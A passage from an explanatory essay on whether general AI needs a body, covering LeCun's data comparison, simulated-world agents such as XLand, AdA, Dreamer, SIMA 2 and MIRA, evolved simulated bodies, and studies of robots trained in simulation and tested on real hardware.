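The child's figure is the number of seconds awake (57.6 million) multiplied by the number of fibres and the rate per fibre. The waking time of 16,000 hours is reasonable, at about 11 hours a day, and anatomists agree on roughly a million fibres per eye. The rate is the least certain number. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea pig retinas, that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. That is a little over one byte per fibre per second, so the later version is much more realistic. The claim that a small child has seen about 50 times as much data as a language model therefore depends mostly on a rate that is probably ten times too high.

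In four years, a child receives about as much data through the eyes as a language model receives from its training text, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. The usual objection is that the number of raw bytes doesn't measure useful information. Most of what a child sees at one moment is almost the same as what the child saw a moment earlier, and both eyes see nearly the same scene. As an invented example, suppose a computer could compress the visual data to a hundredth of its size and the text to a quarter. The text would then take up about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, roughly 20 times more than the 10¹² bytes of visual data.

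LeCun answers that repetition makes learning possible. Successive images must resemble each other for a network to learn that objects move smoothly, as the networks trained on the chicks' virtual chamber did. Random noise can't be compressed, and a network can learn nothing from it. He is right about this, but his answer undermines the comparison, because neither raw nor compressed bytes measure how much there is to learn, which depends on the learner and the task.

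Blind children provide a better test, because they miss nearly all of the data in LeCun's calculation and still develop general intelligence. That data therefore can't be what makes a four-year-old intelligent. Blind children do receive a great deal of data through touch and movement, which LeCun could add to his total. Children also start with priors from evolution, which the calculation leaves out.

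In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and on the words adults spoke in the recordings. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A small sample of a child's experience can therefore teach some links between words and things, although this network learned far less than the child.

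Even if LeCun is right that models need visual data, his argument supports training them on video more directly than it supports giving them a body. He appears to agree. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which grew out of his approach, learned by filling in hidden parts of videos, according to Jiang. Ma and Narayanan also cite networks that learned physical ideas such as gravity from images alone. A body would let a model choose what to look at and see the effects of its own actions, but LeCun's calculation includes neither of these benefits.

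Children also learn to talk from far less language than a large language model is trained on. A child who hears 10 million words a year has heard 40 million by the age of four, while a corpus of 30 trillion tokens contains more than 500,000 times as many. Something other than the quantity of language must explain how quickly children learn. It could be their senses, inherited priors, or the people who respond to them, and LeCun's figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

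### What gets into writing

Text conveys something well when people often write about it and words can capture its structure. The distances between cities, the order of historical events, the similarity of colours, the rules of games and methods for testing an idea all leave traces across millions of sentences, so a learner can work out roughly where Paris is without having been there.

Text conveys much less of what people know how to do but don't describe. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, such as how hard to grip an egg or how to shift one's weight on a slippery floor. Xu's results suggest that text only faintly conveys even people's sense of which actions go with which words. Exact layouts fall between the two cases. Directions can in principle determine a whole street map, but only if the routes are varied enough, and people mostly write down the routes that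 work.

The weak areas matter most under definitions of AGI that include physical work. They matter less for cognitive work, although reasoning about an unfamiliar object or place may depend on them too. Models can improve in some of these areas without physical experience. Training on images brought the models closer to people on vision, and training on more varied routes improved the taxi networks. For force, balance and timing, a learner probably needs data that records actions and their effects, which a simulated world can also provide.

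## Agents trained in simulated worlds

In a simulated world, a learner can act and see what happens, which it can't do by reading. Most of these agents learn in video games or similar 3D worlds, where their body is little more than a camera that can move and pick things up. Some started with no human data and learned to solve new problems by experimenting, but only problems built from the same parts as their training problems. SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent, can do some tasks in games it has never played, but it started from a pretrained language model and learned from recordings of people.

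### Practice, real and imagined

Reinforcement learning adds an update to the loop in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, in which an agent acts and receives an observation and a reward. The update makes actions that led to reward more likely. Because a reward may come long after the action that earned it, many agents also estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. A classic rule for updating that estimate is

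Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

- s is the present state, a is the action and Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking that action there.
- r is the reward, and s′ is the state that follows.
- max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in the next state.
- γ (gamma), a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.
- α (alpha) sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

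An agent that learns only by acting needs a lot of practice, which is slow in a game and may be dangerous with a robot. A world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so the agent can practise on the model instead and learn from its predictions.

Suppose a corridor has three rooms, A, B and C, with a diamond in C worth a reward of 1. One recording shows a player walking right from A to B. Another shows a player walking right from B to C and taking the diamond, and a third shows a player in A walking left into a wall. No recording shows a player walking all the way from A to C, but a world model trained on these recordings can predict each move.

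The agent now practises inside the model, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every estimate starting at 0. It simulates walking right from B and finding the diamond, so its estimate for that move rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Then it simulates walking right from A, which brings no reward but leads to B, now valued at 0.5, so the estimate for this move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. With repetition, the two estimates approach 1 and 0.9, while the estimate for walking left from A approaches only 0.81, because hitting the wall wastes a step. In the real corridor, the agent walks right twice, a route that none of the recordings shows.

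The method depends on the model being right. If the model wrongly predicted a diamond behind the wall, the agent would learn to walk into the wall, and more imagined practice would only strengthen the habit.

### XLand: millions of games from a few parts

Reinforcement learning had produced agents that played single games superbly, but each had to start training again for the next game. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) tried to train agents that could play many games without further training. They built XLand, a simulated 3D environment that generates its own tasks.

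Each task combines a world, a game and sometimes other players. A program lays out floors and ramps and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. It then builds a goal for each player from simple relations, such as being near an object, holding it or seeing an opponent. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In hide and seek, one player tries to see an opponent who is trying to stay unseen. The agent sees the world through its own camera, reads its goal and receives a reward for every moment the goal is met.

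Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. So before using a task, the system ran ten trial games with the agent and ten with a player that acted at random. It kept the task only if the agent usually did better than the random player but had not already mastered it. The best agent from each generation helped teach the next and also became one of its opponents.

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the fifth and final generation trained for 200 billion steps over 3.4 million tasks. A two-minute game has 900 steps, so this is roughly 850 years of continuous play. The agents used no human recordings and no pretrained language model.

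The best agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, which the researchers had kept out of training. The rest were impossible even for a person, for instance because they required the agent to make an opponent hold something. But a single step of reward was enough to count, so the agent could have reached 95% without playing well. On harder, hand-designed tasks, it averaged 585 points out of a maximum of 900.

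The agent also had some success in situations it could not have met in training. In one, it had to reach a pyramid on a high floor with no ramp, whereas every floor in the training worlds had been accessible. The agent threw objects until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that throwing things may be the agent's default when it has no better option. The agent did recognise the ramp as useful once it had one, but the climb is weaker evidence of planning than it would appear on video.

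The agent walked into a chasm that separated it from its goal and got stuck, because no training world had contained a place it couldn't get out of. It also failed to build several ramps in a row, and it could not lure another player onto a particular floor, even though that player was following it around. An agent given 30 minutes of extra training on an easier luring task learned to do it reliably, so it was able to learn the skill but had not learned it from general training.

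### AdA: learning a new rule within minutes

The XLand agents mostly had to succeed on the first attempt, but their successor, AdA, got several attempts and learned from them. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) describe AdA and the hidden rules they added to XLand. For example, touching a yellow sphere with a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent had to discover such rules by trying combinations, some of which led to a dead end.

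After each attempt the world returned to its starting state, but AdA kept its memory. Training taught it how to learn new tasks by rewarding agents that used early attempts to find out how things worked and later ones to score. During the tests, the connection strengths in its network were fixed, so anything it learned about a new task was stored in its memory of that task.

The agent AdA practised for 100 billion steps, about 420 years of play, on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. It used no human recordings and no language model, although a smaller agent trained in the same way guided its early practice. Its score improved with more attempts on more than 80% of new test tasks. Bauer and colleagues compared it with people on 30 new tasks designed by hand, and AdA and the people improved at similar rates over a few minutes. The people reported lag in the game, which may have lowered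 their scores.

The comparison is impressive but narrow. The people were almost new to XLand, while AdA had centuries of practice with the same shapes, colours and kinds of rule. One task that people could solve and AdA could not required using one object to move another, which rarely happened in training. Watching people solve some of the tasks first sometimes helped AdA a great deal, but it couldn't make up for experience missing from its training.

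### Diamonds from recorded play

To get a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a player must gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, make an iron pickaxe and dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An agent that acts at random will almost never do all of this in the right order.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3, the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings or lessons adapted to its progress. It trained a world model on its own experience of playing the game. Every agent trained this way found diamonds within 100 million steps.

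Its successor did not play at all during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of video from paid human players, with a record of every key press and mouse movement. Training had three stages:

1. A world model learned to predict the next frame of video from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The system learned to imitate the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as collecting wood, and to predict when a task would earn a reward.
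3. The agent practised inside the world model by reinforcement learning. It kept actions that turned out better than expected and avoided the others, while staying fairly close to what the human players had done.

The researchers then gave it an hour in each of 1,000 new Minecraft worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron one in 29%, and obtained diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven worlds. No agent had previously obtained diamonds by learning from recordings alone, though an experienced player would usually succeed. The agent also had help with planning from a fixed list of prompts that specified which item to get next.

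For comparison, Hafner and colleagues trained an agent based on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, to imitate the same players. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of worlds. Dreamer 4 did better without a pretrained language model, and only part of its advantage came from imagined practice. An agent that only imitated players also did better when it was built on the world model than when it was built on Gemma 3. For this kind of skill, training to predict what happens in a video seems to be better preparation than training on text and images.

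The world model also needed little information about actions. Hafner's team trained another version on all the video, with key presses for only 100 hours of it. On two measures of how well its predictions matched real video, this version gained 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having every key press. A separate version had key presses from only one of the game's three regions, but it could still predict the effects of actions fairly well in the other two, where it had seen video without key presses. The passive kitten in the carousel lacked a record of actions, but these results suggest that a learner may need one for only a small part of what it sees.

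The model also has clear limits. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, but the model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves. An agent that practised long plans in such a world could learn things that are false in the real game.

### A language model learns to play

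Genie 3, a world model that Google DeepMind released in 2025, generates worlds that no programmer has built. A user describes a scene or supplies an image, and the model generates a place to explore, frame by frame, as the user moves. It learned from recordings of the real world and of games. According to Hafner and colleagues, it still has trouble with the exact physics of objects, and its controls consist of camera movements and a single button for interacting with things. It is therefore better suited to practising navigation than construction.

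*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that can act in simulated worlds. The team started with Gemini, a model pretrained on text, images and other data, and trained it mainly on recordings of people playing games. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks suggested by people. It sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in a game it controls the same simulated body a human player would. Its training covered ten environments, seven of them commercial games.

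In these environments SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to the success rate of experienced players. The team also tested both agents in two games that were not part of their training, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in each game, and in Minecraft it completed at least one task in 26 of 50 categories. On a sample of these tasks, people new to the games succeeded on only 19% of first attempts in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. But they worked out a game's rules and layout within two or three tasks, after which the team no longer considered them beginners.

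The most relevant comparison for embodiment is with Gemini before it learned to play. On the games used in training, the version the team used to build SIMA 2 completed only 3.2% of tasks, and a larger version completed 7.0%. The SIMA Team concludes that the ability to act in a 3D world doesn't emerge from pretraining on language and images. This was true of these models at these tasks, but better models might need less practice. Part of the difficulty was also producing commands in the right format quickly enough, and some tasks allowed only a few seconds.

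Learning to play games did not make SIMA 2 better at abstract reasoning either. Its scores were lower than those of Gemini before the training, by 15.4% on a mathematics test, 19.5% on a science test and 8.4% on a programming test. The team calls these losses modest. Models often forget some of what they know when they train on something very different, so the losses don't show that having a body harms thinking. But if practice with a simulated body were what models lacked for general intelligence, one might have hoped for some improvement.

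Finally, the team let SIMA 2 train itself in ASKA. One Gemini model can suggest tasks, the agent attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100. In an experiment with a fixed list of tasks, the agent trained on its own scored attempts until its score on every task passed 50, the threshold for success. In some cases it beat the human players' scores. This training used no new human demonstrations, although the team had adjusted the scoring to match human preferences.

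The team also placed SIMA 2 in realistic landscapes and streets generated by Genie 3, where it could find its way to places the user named. The team reported no success rates for these tests, so they show that SIMA 2 can navigate generated worlds but not how reliably.

### MIRA and the gameplay business

The next step was to put several players in one generated world. In July 2026 the French laboratory Kyutai released MIRA, which it developed with the American company General Intuition in collaboration with Epic Games. MIRA imitates Rocket League, a game in which players drive cars to hit a ball into a goal. It generates matches for four players at 20 frames a second and responds to each player's actions. i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act* reports that MIRA learned from 10,000 hours of play by publicly available bots. It therefore needed no recordings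 of people, although people had made both the game and the bots. Because MIRA is a world model and not an agent, it shows that a network can learn the dynamics of a shared game, but not that practising there has made any agent more capable.

General Intuition's broader plan does depend on people. According to the World Economic Forum's company profile, *General Intuition*, it trains agents and world models with help from Medal, a platform where players upload billions of gameplay clips a year. Players tend to upload highlights, so the clips may contain too few ordinary mistakes and recoveries, the kind of variety that helped the networks trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The company hopes what its models learn will transfer to the real world.

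| System | Recordings it learned from | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| XLand agents (2021) | None | None |
| AdA (2023) | None | None |
| Dreamer 3 (2023) | None | None |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | 2,541 hours of human play | None |
| Genie 3 (2025) | Videos of the real world and games | None reported |
| SIMA 2 (2025) | Human play in ten environments | Gemini |
| MIRA (2026) | 10,000 hours of play by bots | None reported |

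The agents trained without human data learned in the narrowest worlds. Nobody has yet shown an agent trained from scratch in a simulation that understands anything close to the range of things SIMA 2 got from Gemini.

### Bodies that evolved in a computer

None of these experiments varied the agent's body, so they can't show whether the body's shape matters for learning. Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*. They evolved simulated bodies, and the agent in each body learned to control it by reinforcement learning, without human recordings or a language model.

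Each run began with 576 different bodies made of jointed limbs. After learning to move, the bodies competed in small groups, and the winner of each group produced a slightly altered copy. The copy inherited its parent's shape but had to learn to move from scratch. The bodies evolved in one of three settings. In the easiest they crossed flat ground, in the second they crossed hills, steps and rubble, and in the hardest they had to push an object to a target over rough ground.

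The researchers then took the most successful bodies from each setting and trained new controllers for them from scratch on eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. Controllers for bodies that had evolved in the hardest setting learned most of these tasks better than controllers for bodies from flat ground, and the difference was especially clear when training was short. Because all the controllers were new, the advantage must have come from the bodies. Gupta and colleagues call a body's ability to make learning easier "morphological intelligence".

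Later generations also learned faster. This is a form of the Baldwin effect, in which evolution favours animals that learn a useful skill quickly, so that descendants show the skill earlier in life than their ancestors did. The evolved bodies were more stable and used less energy, although the competition did not directly reward saving energy. A stable body partly balances itself, so the controller has less to learn.

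*Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) found a similar trend in simulated robots that learned to walk. The average speed a robot gained by learning grew steadily over 30 generations as the robots became larger, with a few long limbs. A larger body may have a higher top speed, so this measure doesn't separate ease of learning from physical ability as well as Gupta's new tasks do.

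These results are good evidence that a suitable body, even a simulated one, can act as a prior, but weak evidence that intelligence needs a body. Every test involved moving or pushing something, so a learner without a body could not have taken part, and the experiment compared good bodies only with worse ones. Some of the new tasks also resembled what the hardest setting had required. Nobody tested whether a better body helps a learner reason, remember or use language.

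### Does general ability need endless new problems?

Many researchers who build these agents hope for open-ended learning, a process that never stops producing new problems and new skills. They reason that an agent with a fixed set of tasks will eventually master them and stop improving, perhaps by relying on habits that are useless elsewhere. If the agent keeps meeting unfamiliar problems, each a little beyond what it can do, such habits keep failing, and the agent does best by becoming good at learning. The SIMA Team calls creating such a process a grand challenge of computer science.

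The XLand experiments support part of this argument. In a simplified version of their training, Stooke and colleagues removed the system that matched tasks to the agent's ability, and the agent's score on its weaker tasks fell by about 65%. Bauer and colleagues found that AdA did better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with one of 200 million, especially when its network was large.

This shows that more and better-chosen problems help, but it doesn't show that the supply must be endless. Most of Gemini's knowledge comes from a large but finite dataset, and that knowledge is a major reason SIMA 2 handles new games better than SIMA 1. People also become generally intelligent after a limited number of experiences.

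A more basic objection is that a simulation contains only what its makers or its data put into it. XLand with hidden rules has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, but they all use the same few shapes, colours and relations. More arrangements of these would not have taught the agents about inescapable pits, because the program never produced one. Stooke and colleagues describe learning in XLand as "limited only by the expressivity of the environment space", which is a large limitation if the aim is general intelligence. The physical world has no such fixed set of elements, so a child in a kitchen can learn about steam, rust and stuck drawers even though nobody planned for it.

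One reply is that a world model can supply what programmers leave out. Genie 3 could generate new places, a language model could generate tasks and score the attempts, and an agent like SIMA 2 could practise indefinitely. Programmers wouldn't have to build every world by hand, and the generated worlds could combine things that never appeared together in the data. But training would still depend on that data. If the world model has never learned how a rusty hinge behaves, its simulation of one will be a guess, and the agent will learn from that guess. A system that generates, simulates and scores its own tasks also needs some outside check, or its mistakes can reinforce each other.

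Another reply is that other agents can supply the new problems. An opponent that learns to hide better makes seeking harder without any change to the rules. In XLand, the other players in the training tasks became stronger over time. Bauer and colleagues suggest that worlds with many agents may be especially important because their complexity has no fixed limit. In a large society, agents might also trade, make agreements or invent customs that no programmer wrote. But XLand's games had at most three players, and MIRA's matches have four. Earlier programs that learned Go by playing against themselves also suggest a limit to this approach, because their opponents became superhuman but every new problem was still about Go.

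The objection is therefore strong against small, closed simulations, and neither reply has yet overcome it in practice. It is weaker against virtual training as a whole, because an agent that learns in live software, such as the internet, encounters websites, faults and requests that its designers neither built nor foresaw.

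## Robots trained in simulation and tested on real hardware

Testing simulation-trained robots on real hardware gives the most direct measure of what virtual training misses about the physical world, because a test in the same simulation can't expose an agent to anything the simulation leaves out. After training almost entirely in simulation, a drone has beaten champion pilots, and humanoid robots have walked up to objects and picked them up. Robots trained this way are much less reliable in places that are new to them, but so are robots that learned from real recordings.

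### Where simulators go wrong

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, write the loss of performance on real hardware, or reality gap, as

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here π is the policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, and J is the total reward the policy can expect in the simulator or in the world. They call the loss a "performance gap" and keep "reality gap" for the mismatches that cause it. Their survey describes many mismatches, including these:

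| Cause | Usual simplification in a simulator | What happens on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Objects touch at points, and friction follows a simple formula | Surfaces deform, and contact switches between sticking, slipping and separating |
| Soft materials | Objects and robot parts are perfectly rigid | Many objects change shape, and the robot's own limbs bend and vibrate under load |
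| Sensor noise | Errors are random and of a fixed size | Errors depend on distance, light, movement and surface |
| Delay | Motors respond at once and every message arrives | Motors lag, and messages arrive late or get lost |
| Wear | The robot never changes | Gears loosen, parts heat up and batteries weaken |

Most of these simplifications save computing time. A modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once on graphics chips, which it could not do if it calculated every contact in detail. Other mismatches would remain no matter how fast computers became. For instance, turbulent air is so sensitive to its starting conditions that even a perfect model could not reproduce a particular gust.

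Training can make a simulator's small errors matter more, because a policy may learn to rely on them to earn its reward. For example, it may learn a grip that works only because the simulator miscalculates the forces between finger and object. The policy then scores very well in training but drops the real object.

### Training in many inaccurate simulators

Engineers can reduce the mismatches by measuring a real robot and adjusting the simulator to fit. Domain randomisation takes another approach, in which the robot practises in many simulators with different physical settings. Training looks for the policy that earns the most reward on average:

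J(π) = average of V(π, λ), with λ drawn at random from P

- λ (lambda) is a list of settings, such as friction, weight, delay and lighting.
- P gives the range of each setting and how likely each value is.
- V(π, λ) is the total reward the policy can expect in a simulator with those settings.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also combines rewards from many environments, but here every environment is a version of the same task.

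Suppose a gripper with two fingers has to lift a block that weighs 5 newtons (about half a kilogram). If each finger presses with force F and the friction coefficient is c, the fingers can hold up to 2cF newtons between them, so the block slips unless F is at least 2.5/c. The robot gets a reward of 1 for holding the block and loses 0.05 for each newton of force.

| Pressure from each finger | Reward if c is always 0.5 | Average reward if c is anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 |
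|---|---|---|
| 5 newtons | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 10 newtons | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

In a single simulator with c = 0.5, the best policy presses with exactly 5 newtons. If the real block is slightly more slippery, the robot drops it. When c varies evenly across the range, 5 newtons is enough only half the time, so the best policy presses with 10 newtons. It never drops the block, but it squeezes harder than most blocks require.

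A policy with memory can avoid much of this loss. It can press lightly at first, detect whether the block slips, and then use only as much force as this block needs. It doesn't need to be given the value of c, because it can infer it from the results of its actions. If it could identify c at once, its average reward would be about 0.73.

The identical-signals argument required a simulator that matched the world exactly, whereas domain randomisation only requires the world to resemble something within the range of the training simulators. But changing a simulator's settings can't add an effect that it lacks. For example, a simulator of rigid objects can't simulate a crumpling towel, whatever its friction setting.

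### A hand that solved a Rubik's cube

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration on a difficult task. OpenAI trained a network to control a five-fingered robot hand. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to learn to turn them and flip the cube without dropping it. It practised in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, over several months of real time.

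Training began in one simulator whose settings came from measurements of the real hand. The system then repeatedly moved one setting to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. It automatically widened the range if the policy did well enough and narrowed it if the policy did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

The researchers tested the policy by having the hand scramble a solved cube, which is as difficult as solving one and easier to set up. The full sequence had 26 turns and 17 flips. In ten trials, the best policy completed at least half of the sequence six times and all of it twice. The cube in these trials had sensors that measured the angle of each face. When cameras had to supply the face angles as well, the hand got halfway twice and never finished.

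The clearest evidence for wide ranges comes from a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to up to 50 target positions in a row. Akkaya and colleagues trained two policies for the same time, one with ranges that people had chosen and one with ranges that grew during training. The first averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand, while the second averaged 40.5 and 13.3. The simulated scores therefore did not predict which policy would work better on the real hand.

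Randomisation mattered just as much for vision. A network trained on images without it misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees in reality. When the training images had randomised lighting, colours and camera positions, the errors were about 7 degrees in simulation and 8 in reality.

The researchers found good evidence that the policy used its memory to identify the physical settings. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took an average of about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. When the researchers erased the memory partway through, the policy slowed down and then recovered. They also trained a probe on the memory, like the one that recovered the board from Othello-GPT. At the start of a trial, the probe could only guess whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but after the policy had handled the cube for a few seconds, the probe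 was right more than 80% of the time. It did little better than chance at judging weight, which probably matters less for turning a face. These tests all took place in simulation, so they show that the policy could adapt to a new simulator but only suggest that it adapted to the real hand in the same way.

All of the training was virtual, but the project still depended on real measurements. The researchers recorded how the real fingers moved in response to commands and corrected the simulated hand to match. They also strengthened parts of the real hand that kept breaking. An older policy for the block task had once averaged 18.8 successes but averaged only 4.0 when they ran it again, presumably because the equipment had changed. These averages are rough because each policy had only ten trials.

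### Swift and its 50 seconds of real flight

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced against three human champions. The drones flew three laps through seven gates, at speeds that can exceed 100 kilometres an hour. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the other drone, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

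Swift first practised in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on a desktop workstation. The researchers then flew it on the real track for about 50 seconds and recorded how its movements and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulator's predictions. They added these differences to the simulator and trained Swift there for another 20 million steps.

Swift relied on more real flight than the figure of 50 seconds suggests. The simulator's model of air resistance also came from flights on the same track, where a motion-capture system measured the forces. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this with the week of practice that the human pilots had there.

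Swift was trained without randomised physics. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics and sensor errors, Swift succeeded, but a policy trained with domain randomisation could not complete one lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had real data. When they gave the other policies the same information about sensor errors, those policies got further around the track, but only Swift finished reliably. Randomisation encourages caution, and a policy that leaves a safety margin for every possible gust will fly too slowly to win a race.

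Swift was superhuman in a very narrow setting. It had learned one track, and its vision could fail if the lighting changed. It was not trained to recover from a crash, whereas a human pilot can hit something at full speed and still finish the race if the drone can fly. Swift also had some advantages over human pilots. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert, and it could sense its own acceleration.

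### Humanoids that never practised in the real world

Walking was one of the first skills to transfer well. Aljalbout and colleagues report that practice in thousands of parallel simulations has produced four-legged robots that cope with difficult terrain, and more recently robots that walk on two legs. Combining walking with handling objects is harder, because a small error in where the robot stops also puts its hand in the wrong place.

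*VIRAL* (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid entirely in simulation to walk back and forth between tables, putting down one object and picking up another. A "teacher" policy, which knew the exact state of the simulated world, trained a "student" policy that had only camera images. In its best run on the real robot, the student completed 54 cycles in a row. The researchers had adjusted the simulated hands and cameras to match the real ones.

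*FetchMan* (2026) reports a similar task on the same kind of robot. The robot had to find its way to an object and grasp it in scenes it had never encountered, using only cameras on its head and wrist. It succeeded in 73.3% of real attempts, with no real-world practice and no real demonstrations.

The result depended heavily on two design choices. The policy transferred to the real robot when it used DINOv3, a vision network that Meta had already trained on a huge collection of photographs. When it used SigLIP, another pretrained vision network, it still succeeded 42% of the time in simulation but never completed the whole task in reality. The policy also failed every real attempt at the whole task when it specified absolute joint positions instead of small changes to the current positions. All these versions used the same simulator, so the failures could be fixed without improving it. Although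 FetchMan used no real robot data, its vision network had learned from photographs of the real world.

### Mixing simulation, web data and real recordings

Many of the best-known robot models are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. They usually start from a network trained on text and images from the web, then learn from recordings of real robots, most of which are controlled by people. One example, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, is a common standard for comparison. NVIDIA's GR00T models also learn from simulated robots and videos of people.

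Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation*, call real robot data irreplaceable because it has the lighting, materials and errors that a robot will meet in use. But each recording takes equipment, space and an operator's time. Rare failures, such as an object slipping or a path becoming blocked, are slow and sometimes dangerous to stage. The white paper comes from a company team that builds simulation infrastructure and so has an interest in stressing the drawbacks of real data, but few roboticists would dispute them.

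Two studies varied the training data and tested the resulting policies on real robots. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained humanoids on either simulated or real demonstrations. *InstructMove* (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of the same pretrained π0.5 model on different data.

| Study | Demonstrations used for training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| *Zero-HLM* | 100 simulated per task | 43.3% |
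| *Zero-HLM* | 100 real per task | 46.7% |
| *Zero-HLM* | 800 simulated per task | 66.7% |
| *InstructMove* | 200 simulated | Reached the object 52%, lifted it 22% |
| *InstructMove* | 2,000 simulated | Reached 56%, lifted 30% |
| *InstructMove* | 2,000 simulated and 200 real | Reached 68%, lifted 36% |

In *Zero-HLM*, a simulated demonstration was nearly as useful as a real one, and 800 simulated demonstrations are much easier to make than 800 real ones. The 800 simulated demonstrations helped even more when the researchers changed the robot's starting point, the table or the objects. The policy trained on them succeeded 69% of the time in these conditions, compared with 23% for the policy trained on 100 real demonstrations. Training on 800 real demonstrations might have worked better still, but the researchers did not test this.

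*InstructMove* offers weak evidence for the common view that a little real data improves a policy trained in simulation. The policy succeeded in 28 of 50 attempts without real data and 34 of 50 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The real demonstrations also used the same five objects as the test.

Earlier training on other data seems to matter more. In *HyperSim* (2026), the pretrained model π0 and a smaller network called ACT learned from identical simulated demonstrations, and π0 did better by 25 to 55 percentage points on every measure. The two networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. *MolmoB0T* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison because its two models have the same design. The model trained on simulated demonstrations clearly outperformed the one trained on DROID, a large collection of real demonstrations, when each made 120 attempts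 to pick up objects and put them down.

The robot arm in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones, succeeded only 35% of the time.

### In an unfamiliar home

Most of these tests took place in laboratories, but *SimVLA* (2026) included tests in a real home. It compared a model trained entirely in simulation with versions of π0.5 trained further on real demonstrations of the same tasks. Scores measured progress through each task, so partial success counted. The π0.5 model with 200 real demonstrations per task scored 67.8% in a mock kitchen, where conditions were like those of its training, but 29% in the real home and 21.3% in a pantry. The simulation-trained model averaged 54.4% and did about equally well in all three places.

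π0.5 fell from 67.8% to 29% because it had learned to work in one kitchen and had not learned to handle the differences in another. This is not a reality gap, since π0.5 had learned from real robots. A simulator can easily supply hundreds of kitchens, which is probably why the simulated training held up better, although 54.4% is still far too low for a household robot. Success rates are often modest even when the location does not change. *λ0* (2026), a humanoid model trained partly on first-person videos recorded by people, completed 62.5% of attempts at four real tasks. The best of its rivals, which included π0.5 and a GR00T model, completed 40%.

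At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the humanoid maker Unitree, similarly said that the biggest bottleneck in embodied AI is that robots don't generalise well enough, as the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026) reports. His view is notable because Unitree sells robot bodies, yet he blames the software that controls them. He was also announcing that Unitree was developing its own robot models.

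### Simulators, learning methods or hardware?

Training in simulation, with little or no real practice, has been enough for walking, flying a known course and many tasks that involve picking up and putting down objects. The important physics in these tasks is fairly simple or easy to measure. Real data should help most with soft objects, complicated contact and people, which simulators model least well. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated people usually follow preset movements and basic reactions, which would not prepare a robot well for a household with children.

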